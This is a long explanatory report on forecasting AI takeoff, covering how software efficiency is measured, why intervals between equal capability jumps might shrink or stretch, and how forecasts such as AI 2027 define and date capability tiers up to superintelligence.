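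One variant of Forethought's 2025 model includes the extra software doubling that Davidson's serial analysis reserves for shortening training runs. Davidson and Houlden reran their simulation with this change and found almost no difference. The chance of fitting three or more years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. Retraining doesn't lower the chance because, although it makes progress accelerate more slowly, it also makes the later slowdown gentler, since the company can let its runs lengthen again. Even this variant represents the length of a run only as a relative speed, so no particular run marks the start of a generation.

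The models' forecasts depend heavily on their input growth rates. The Full Takeoff Model predicted human-level AI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the same model with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Measuring software efficiency

A developer can count chips, but researchers have to infer software efficiency by comparing models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026), this requires each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. Companies often keep training compute secret, and capability benchmarks quickly become less useful because new models soon reach the top scores.

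One method is to choose a capability level and see how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Few models exist at each level, so a single pair can distort the result. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out about a month apart and performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, over a year. At that rate, a 100x generation would take less than three months. Ho treats such results as outliers but says they undermine his trust in the method.

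The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once, and it depends more on its assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company has equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this false assumption could bias the result substantially in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

The choice of benchmark matters as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to reduce this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their model predicts the score of a system $m$ on a benchmark $b$ as

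$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models, and the resulting order broadly matched users' experience.

A single number still leaves out differences between systems. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A change that improves only a model's coding would count as a large efficiency gain on the first benchmark and none on the second. Even on a single scale, Ho and colleagues got different rates from different calculations. Their main method gave a 6x yearly improvement in software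 efficiency, with a range from 2x to 50x across model families. A standard regression gave 20x, and a more direct comparison gave 10x.

They also propose the gap between two well-known models as a unit, which could define a generation without an estimate of efficiency. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models gain about 0.55 a year, so one "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" of 1.05 takes a little under two years. This definition needs no information about training compute, but it depends entirely on the assumption that one number can represent capability, which they acknowledge is false.

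### When software and chips can't be separated

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which works only if a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor. There is some evidence that it doesn't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained language models with older and newer methods at several scales, and compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extending the same trend to $10^{23}$ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000.

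Between the two measured points, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If effective compute is measured against the LSTM, a tenfold larger cluster would therefore count as a 26-fold gain, or 1.4 generations at 10x per generation, even without any algorithmic progress.

The finding matters most when the number of chips is fixed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and amount of data. If so, much of what forecasters recorded as steady progress from new ideas came from applying a few ideas at larger scale. Those gains end when the number of chips stops growing, and the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would have to come from new methods or better data.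 *GATE* also lists this as a limitation, because it treats algorithmic progress as a single factor that doesn't vary with the scale of compute.

The largest experiment, however, used only about $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the figure for $10^{23}$ extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test gains from post-training or better data. Ho doubts that scale explains everything, since models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. After looking into the question, he thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

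Distillation causes a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute, a reduction of about 33x. By the usual definition that is a gain in software efficiency, and it counts as five generations if each one is a 2x step. But Epoch AI points out that the developer can't use this gain to get a more capable model from the same compute.

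The definition fails altogether if a new method does something that older methods couldn't do with any amount of compute. Its efficiency gain over the older methods is then infinite, and so is the generation count. Davidson and Houlden think that 30 years of progress in a single year would need either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or, more likely, a new paradigm that makes large advances without much growth in effective compute.

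### The interval under different rates

Published estimates of software progress differ enough to change the generation interval by a factor of several. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate is about 3x a year, and Eth and Davidson took their starting doubling time of eight months from it. Using scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI calculates 2.23x a year for runs of around $10^{23}$ FLOP. A 2025 estimate by Scher has a median of 16x a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10x a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

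Ho's tenfold rate covers software alone, while Forethought's covers chips and software together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at about 5x a year for the largest models. Combined with Ho's rate, that makes effective compute grow about 50-fold a year. Forethought's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would then equal 3.5 to 9.4 years of recent progress, instead of 6 to 16 years.

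| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | Months per 100x step, chips fixed | Months per 100x step, training compute growing 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extended to $10^{23}$ FLOP | 2.23x | 69 | 23 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 3x | 50 | 20 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6x | 31 | 16 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10x | 24 | 14 |
| Scher, median | 16x | 20 | 13 |

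The interval depends only on the logarithm of the growth rate, so differences between intervals understate the disagreement about rates. Ho's range of 2x to 50x a year is a 25-fold difference, but with chips fixed, the 100x interval falls only from 80 months to 14.

Growth in chips further narrows the gap between the estimates. When training compute grows 5x a year, the slowest estimate in the table gives an interval almost twice as long as the fastest. With chips fixed, it is about three and a half times as long. Leading models may be closer to the fixed-chip case than the 5x figure suggests, because Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. A software intelligence explosion is by definition the fixed-chip case, so forecasts of one have the widest spread.

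## Why intervals between equal jumps shrink or stretch

At a constant growth rate, every 100x step in effective compute takes as long as the one before it. During takeoff, the rate changes. The steps get shorter if AI researchers improve faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and longer if they don't.

### Better machines and faster machines

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he argued that this machine could design better ones and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument is only about the machine's ability, not about how long the next machine would take to arrive or how much better it would have to be.

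The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) kept the argument in that form in *The Singularity*. If humans design a machine more intelligent than themselves, Chalmers reasons, it will be better than humans at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that humans could design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

A sequence of machines that each improve on the last could still slow down. If they score 100, 150, 175 and 187.5 on some scale, with each gain half the previous one, none ever reaches 200. Each could also take twice as long to build as the one before. Chalmers treats faster design separately and calls it a speed explosion. If processors double in speed every two years, and human-level AIs running on them design the next ones, the doublings might take two years, then one, then six months, and so on, all within four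 years. His core sense of "singularity" requires neither a speed explosion nor growth to infinity.

Time enters the argument with Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. Once AI researchers match the whole human computer science community, he reasoned, there are twice as many researchers and the halving time drops to two years. His equations are

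$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

Here $c$ is the size of the research community, humans and machines together, and $x$ is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Yearly spending on AI researchers is $R$, scaled so that $R = 1$ at the starting prices would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The constant $A$ is $(\ln 2)/4$, which makes $x$ double every four years if $c$ stays at 1.

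In Solomonoff's equations, the community grows to infinity in 4.62 years if $R$ is 1, 11.11 years if it is 0.1, and 21.51 years if it is 0.01. He took the infinity to mean that the equations fail near that date, but he thought hundredfold growth within the 11 years was very likely.

With $R = 0.1$, the successive cost halvings in his equations take about 3.3, 2.3, 1.6 and 1.1 years, so each takes about 70% as long as the one before. This pattern depends on keeping $A$ constant, which means that a community twice as large always makes progress twice as fast, however much it has already discovered.

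### The ratio b

Let $b$ be the length of one doubling divided by the length of the doubling before it. In Solomonoff's example, $b$ is about 0.7. If the first doubling takes time $D$, the next ones take $Db$, $Db^2$ and so on, and the total time for $n$ doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

$$T_n = D + Db + \dots + Db^{n-1} = D\,\frac{1-b^n}{1-b}.$$

When $b$ is below 1, an unlimited number of doublings has the same kind of time limit as a chain of ever-shorter training runs:

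$$T_\infty = \frac{D}{1-b}.$$

The table shows how far apart two curves end up when both start with a doubling of three months.

| Ratio b | Length of doublings 1 to 5, in months | Total for five | Total for an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.0, 2.1, 1.5, 1.0, 0.7 | 8.3 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 15 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 3.0, 3.6, 4.3, 5.2, 6.2 | 22.3 months | no limit |

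At $b = 0.7$, the first ten doublings take 9.7 months and the next ten take about eight days. At $b = 1.2$, the first ten take six and a half years. Real progress at $b = 0.7$ would hit some limit before the tenth month, so the formula is best treated as describing the part of the curve where $b$ stays roughly constant.

### The same curve in larger steps

A forecaster who counts generations in larger jumps will see sharper acceleration on the same curve. If each doubling takes $b$ times as long as the last, a generation of $k$ doublings takes $b^k$ times as long as the previous generation. With $b = 0.7$, each 10x generation (3.32 doublings) takes about 0.31 times as long as the one before.

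| Size of a generation | Length relative to the last, b = 0.7 | First generation | Second generation | Length relative to the last, b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 70% | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | 120% |
| 4x | 49% | 5.1 months | 2.5 months | 144% |
| 10x | 31% | 6.9 months | 2.1 months | 183% |
| 100x | 9% | 9.1 months | 0.8 months | 336% |

Every row covers the same ten months. With a 2x step, progress seems to speed up gently. With a 100x step, one generation takes nine months, and all the others fit into the last month.

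The claim that each generation takes half as long as the last therefore means little without a step size. If the generations are doublings and the first takes three months, the series ends after six months. If they are 10x steps, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last ($b = 0.81$), and with the same first doubling the series ends after about 16 months.

### Where b comes from

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show what sets the ratio between successive intervals. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers make the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, and keep shrinking, so the total time approaches eight months.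 Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so the intervals shrink only if the work needed per doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

Their returns parameter, $r$, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each software doubling therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, and twice as many AI researchers do it, so

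$$b = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

Intervals shrink when $r$ is above 1 and stretch when it is below 1. In one example from Eth and Davidson, AI software capacity first doubles in a month. With $r = 0.7$, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so capacity still grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year, counting the first month. With $r = 3$, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

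Davidson's estimates of how many times software must double before its pace doubles can be converted to $b$, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. If the pace doubles after five software doublings, then $b^5 = 1/2$ and $b$ is about 0.87. In Forethought's August 2025 model, the figure is roughly 20, so $b$ is about 0.97 and each doubling takes almost as long as the last.

The AI Futures Project applied the same ratio to its own forecasts in December 2025. The takeoff model behind AI 2027 had set $r$ at 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which gives a $b$ between 0.64 and 0.78. In the group's new model, the median $b$ is 1.2 when research taste is the only driver of progress. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from results. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least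 as sharply as in the AI 2027 model.

Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group based this estimate on how fast AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures. The full model also includes growing compute and better automated coding, which speed up takeoff, so a median of 1.2 doesn't mean the group expects a slow one. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder.

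These estimates are for doublings of the progress multiplier, so they don't convert directly into the effective-compute generations in the tables above. Suppose the multiplier doubles once for every three doublings of effective compute. Then a $b$ of 0.7 per multiplier doubling is $0.7^{1/3}$, or 0.89, per doubling of effective compute, and a 10x generation takes 67% as long as the last, rather than the 31% it would take without the conversion. The conversion can make the intervals in an explosive forecast appear to shrink slowly, but it never turns shrinking intervals into stretching ones.

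### Harder ideas and scarce compute

The main evidence that intervals would shrink comes from fields where researchers have measured how much software improved as research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collect estimates by Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r | b | Five doublings, if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 | 22 months |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 | 13 months |
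| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 | 10 months |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 | 10 months |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers (a class of logic problem) | 3.5 | 0.61 | 7 months |

Only the chess estimate implies that intervals stretch. Eth and Davidson trust the image recognition estimate most because it is closest to modern AI, but its range of 0.8 to 2.4 allows either outcome. That estimate also uses the number of researchers in the field to measure research effort, which may not track the real input well.

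They raise their estimate of $r$ to between 1 and 4 to account for post-training gains and new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments during the period measured, and some of the progress might not have happened with a fixed supply. Five doublings take about eight months at an $r$ of 2 and almost eight years at an $r$ of 0.5.

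In reply to this compute objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. They add that researchers can learn from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop uninformative runs early, and shift research to areas such as prompting that need little compute. They concede that these workarounds might themselves slow progress.

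The objection is harder to answer for training runs. Some algorithms show their advantage only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. In its September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought accepts that algorithmic progress might run half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve $r$ and could plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. An $r$ of 2 would fall to 1, so $b$ would rise from 0.71 to 1 and doublings would stop getting faster. An $r$ of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and each doubling would take 35% longer than the last.

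The chip stock would probably keep growing, though, and AI's economic output could help pay for it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this second loop alongside the research loop. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. That is much slower than in software-only forecasts, and it depends on the economy being able to respond to AI in time.

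### Data

AI companies have drawn much of their better training data from people, by filtering what people wrote or paying experts for demonstrations. Above human level, people can no longer supply better data. Forethought expects AI to make its own higher-quality data by thinking for longer, or by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but expects this to be harder than copying experts.

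The essay also describes a "paradigm tax". An AI learns today's methods from millions of human-written posts and programs, but no such body of text exists for a method it has just invented. So it may fall back below human level on the techniques it created.

Forethought replies that both problems slow every later step by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, the three-month doubling in the example becomes 4.5 months and the ten-month series becomes 15 months, but $b$ stays at 0.7. Forethought expects data problems to at most double the length of the explosion. But a fixed minimum length for training runs would eventually stop the intervals from shrinking.

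The reply depends on the handicap staying constant, and there is little evidence on whether it does. If each new paradigm were further from anything humans had written, the handicap might grow. At $b = 0.7$, it would have to grow by more than 43% per doubling to cancel the acceleration. At $b = 0.87$, 15% would be enough. So data could turn a gradual explosion into a fizzle much more easily than a sharp one.

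Some sceptics think the handicap would limit progress before any intelligence explosion began. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that research skill depends on knowledge people have never written down, and that recording it would take months or years. He also doubts that an automated researcher would be good at finding new paradigms. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI developers, says the work depends on scarce human experts.

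Davidson answers that AI could develop a learning algorithm that needs far less data. Transformer gives the comparison of a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours. This shows that such learning is possible, but not how long it would take to find the algorithm. If Reed is right, the first doubling starts years later, possibly with the same $b$.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's feedback is strong enough for progress to speed up without any growth in staff or chips. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration, and it is the same condition as a $b$ below 1. Their test multiplies three quantities:

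$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second is the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built on the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues. The third is the number of index points gained when software efficiency grows about 2.7-fold, or one unit on a natural log scale.

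Cunningham and colleagues set the growth ratio at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled a year, and the third quantity at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They compare this threshold with the gains from Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point over those 16 points, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would be about 4% per point.

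If doubling research effort also doubles the rate of discovery, a gain of 9% per point corresponds to a $b$ of about 1.35 with staff and chips fixed. Whether a gain passes the threshold is sensitive to the growth ratio, however. The tripling of software efficiency is an estimate from 2024. With Ho's later estimate of tenfold a year and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would pass and 4% would not. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed here, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

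Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note in METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, such as optimizing code, where results are easy to check. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a tenth. The whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient, but improving that process alone can never double the run's efficiency, however fast the AI gets. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Intervals shrink while AI works on the parts it is good at, then stretch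 until it learns to improve the others.

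## A generation as a named capability tier

Under the capability-tier rule, a generation begins when an AI system first meets the definition of the next tier on a list that forecasters wrote before they started forecasting. An AI that does half of a researcher's job a hundred times faster doesn't begin a new generation if the next tier requires the whole job. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe can therefore begin and end within one generation.

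The most detailed forecast of this kind is the takeoff supplement to AI 2027. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimate how long it would take to reach three further tiers if the company got no more computing power for training.

### Four tiers and their definitions

- A superhuman coder does the coding part of AI research, which includes building and running experiments but not choosing them. With 5% of its compute budget, the company can run 30 agents for every human researcher it has, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.
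- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same requirements for the whole job of the best human researcher, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is as fast and as numerous, and also much better. On a logarithmic scale, it is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one.
- Artificial superintelligence has the same twofold lead at every cognitive task, measured against the best and the median professional in each whole field.

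The definitions count agents per researcher, but a company can't reach a tier by cutting staff, because Kokotajlo and Lifland use the staff it would have had without automation, as projected in 2025. A company's chip supply still affects whether a model qualifies. The same weights could qualify as a superhuman coder at a company with ten million chips and fall short at one with a million chips and the same number of researchers.

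| Tier | Progress multiplier | Years for humans alone to reach the next tier (80% range) | Projected date (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
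| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | none | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

### How long humans alone would take

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate each gap by imagining that the company has just built a system at one tier and may not use it for research. The same human researchers have to reach the next tier on the same chips, and no training run may use more computing power than the one that produced the existing system.

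The forecast considers four cases for the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. There is a 15% chance that nothing is missing. There is a 25% chance that the missing skills need new training tasks that cost no more to run than the old ones, which people would take about two years to build. There is a 30% chance that the new training would cost much more, and people would need about five years to find more efficient methods first. There is a 30% chance that the obstacle is scientific, such as an inability to learn from little data, which would also take about five years to overcome. The four-year median summarizes the three cases in which something is missing.

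They calculate the 19 years for the next gap from a formula. They assume that the company has accumulated $S = 10$ years' worth of human research when AI first matches its median researcher, and that people would need another $x = 5$ years to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher. Accumulated research then grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. By definition, the gap to a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large, so they apply the factor twice:

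$$H = (S+x)\left[\left(\frac{S+x}{S}\right)^2 - 1\right] = 15 \times (2.25 - 1) = 18.75 \text{ years}.$$

The result is very sensitive to $x$, which is a guess. If $x$ is 10 years instead of 5, $H$ rises from 19 years to 60.

They estimate that the last gap is about 1.5 times as large as the one before. The same formula gives 80 years for it, and their simulation, which varies the inputs, gives a median of 95. The upper end of the simulation's 80% range is a million years. They think this is probably too high, but say it is at least conceivable that progress would slow that much with a fixed stock of chips.

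### How much each tier speeds up research

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the multiplier for a superhuman coder by multiplying several smaller gains. Concentrating chips on the most important project makes research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Running smaller experiments and wasting less compute each multiply the speed by 1.2 to 2, and testing more in each experiment multiplies it by 1.1 to 1.5. There may also be a small loss because the AI coders are copies with the same blind spots. Together these give a multiplier of 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5.

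The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters thought that was too high, so they used two estimates based on surveys instead. One starts with researchers who work 30 times faster but have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking, which reduces the gain to about 7. Having 30 times as many workers triples that gain, and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. A lack of diversity cuts the result roughly in half, to 26. The other estimate starts from interviews with five current or former employees of frontier AI companies and gives 24. The two estimates are less independent than they seem, because both include the same 2.5 multiplier for researcher quality.

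For the higher tiers, Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on eight friends who are current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers. They asked them how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times, and better choice of experiments accounted for 3.25 of that. A superintelligent AI researcher is two of these median-to-best steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The further factor of eight for superintelligence is a rough judgement.

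### From years to months

Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier gives the calendar time. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that this is legitimate because both numbers describe progress at the same stage, when the remaining ideas are equally hard to find. By contrast, the separate model that he and Kokotajlo used to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive assumed that AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth of software efficiency, even though each further gain is harder to get.

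If the multiplier stayed at 5 all the way from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, four years of human work would take 9.6 months. If it were 25 throughout, the work would take 1.9 months. Suppose instead that the multiplier rises evenly on a logarithmic scale as the work gets done, from $m_0$ at the start to $m_1$ at the end. When a fraction $p$ of the work is complete, the multiplier is $m_0(m_1/m_0)^p$, so the calendar time is

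$$t = H\int_0^1 \frac{dp}{m_0\,(m_1/m_0)^p} = H\,\frac{1/m_0 - 1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}.$$

For the step to superhuman AI researcher, this is $4 \times 0.16 / 1.61$, or 0.40 years. The table compares the results for all three gaps with those obtained by assuming that the multiplier grows by a constant percentage each calendar month.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Months if the multiplier rises with progress | Months if it rises with the calendar | Published median, in months |
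|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for the last two gaps match the progress version, although their description sounds like the calendar version. They write that the multiplier rises "over time" and, in a footnote, that the interpolation is exponential.

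The first gap also fits the progress version, once the 15% chance of no gap is included. That chance makes the overall median the 41st percentile of the other cases, which is about 3.4 years of human work instead of 4. This converts to 4.0 months, which rounds to the published 0.3 years. The calendar version would also round to 0.3, but the two versions differ at the 90th percentile. The published figure there is 0.95 years, and the progress version gives 0.96, compared with 0.77 for the calendar version.

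Kokotajlo and Lifland give a range of 0.04 to 56 years for the gap between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher, but the upper bound looks like a mistake. Their 380 human-only years convert to about 6 years, and of the two upper bounds, only 6 years is consistent with their projected range, which ends in 2034.

The intervals get shorter even though each gap would take humans about five times as long as the one before. On average, research runs 10 times faster than it would with humans alone during the first gap, 64 times faster during the second and almost 600 times faster during the third. The forecast therefore depends on the multiplier growing faster than the difficulty. Halving all four multipliers would double every interval. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had kept a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, with the same tenfold rise after it, the second gap would take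 about a week.

Their date ranges don't include this uncertainty because the simulation varies the human-only times but not the multipliers, a limitation they acknowledge. They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch for estimates. Three of them put the gap from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher at a median of 11.5 years for humans alone and one year with AI. The forecasters thought the work was easier but expected it to take more than three times as long with AI, which implies a multiplier of around 11 instead of 64.

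### Why the intervals don't add up to the dates

The three hand-calculated gaps total about 10 months, which would put superintelligence in January 2028, but the published median is April 2028. The difference comes from adding medians of skewed distributions. A gap can be a few months shorter than its median or decades longer, and one very long gap delays every later tier. Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that the first two gaps are correlated, so if the first is long, the second usually is too.

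The same effect makes it misleading to subtract one tier's median date from another's. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives medians of 2032 for an AI that can replace a company's coders and 2035 for one that matches top experts at everything. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two AIs is 1.25 years. A reader who wants a generation interval from a tier forecast needs the forecaster's direct estimate of it.

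### A longer list with a lower first step

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has five main tiers, in order: Automated Coder, superhuman AI researcher, superintelligent AI researcher, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and artificial superintelligence.

The Automated Coder is easier to reach than the superhuman coder of AI 2027. A superhuman coder has to replace a workforce in which every human coder works 30 times faster and has 30 copies, while an Automated Coder only has to match the company's actual coders working without AI. A 2027 date for the superhuman coder and a 2028 date for the Automated Coder therefore refer to different achievements, and the easier one has the later date.

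In the model, a superhuman AI researcher must match the best human at research taste, but no longer has to be 30 times faster and more numerous. TED-AI matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. More precisely, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Superintelligence exceeds the best human at those jobs by twice the margin by which the best human exceeds the median professional. The AI Futures Project defines the median professional by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, an American university admissions test, was trained for the job, so that the standard doesn't depend on how many people work in a profession.

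The model simulates how much coding and research taste improve instead of giving each tier a fixed multiplier. Takeoff usually takes longer than in the AI 2027 supplement, but the model gives a 38% chance that superintelligence follows the superhuman coder at least as fast as the supplement's median. It also gives less weight to very slow takeoffs than the supplement does, because the company's supply of compute keeps growing.

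With Lifland's settings, superintelligence arrives within three years of the Automated Coder in 43% of simulations. His own estimate is higher, at 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His median for the gap between the two milestones is two years, but in the interview he put the 80th percentile at about ten. Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to the two forecasters' different estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

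### The 2026 revisions

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, so the time between the two tiers barely changed.

One reason was that AI systems were completing longer coding tasks sooner than expected. Another was that Kokotajlo changed how he would recognise an Automated Coder. He had expected it to have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was, he lowered that to one year. The definition of the tier stayed the same, but he now thought a system could meet it with a weaker test result.

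The forecast date for a tier depends heavily on how well a test result corresponds to that tier. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reports that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether each doubling of the length of task an AI can complete is easier than the last.

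In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now about 2x, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

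All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo says this makes him somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge they may have been biased towards values that matched their existing views. The August forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing them down. Earlier forecasts weren't clear about this, so any difference in dates may partly come from a change in the question.

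It will also be hard to tell when a tier has arrived. To check for an Automated Coder, a company would have to compare its engineers working without AI to AI working without the engineers. METR has tried to measure uplift by having people work without AI, but AXRP interviewer Daniel Filan says this is no longer practical because hardly anyone wants to work without it.

### Milestones that AI companies set

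AI companies set their own milestones, which don't match the forecasters' lists. OpenAI's are an automated research intern and then an automated AI researcher, with a target date of March 2028 for the researcher. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached the intern milestone, by its own definition and measurements. The intern does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work and set the priorities. To qualify, a system doesn't have to be able to replace a coding staff, so the intern can arrive before the Automated Coder.

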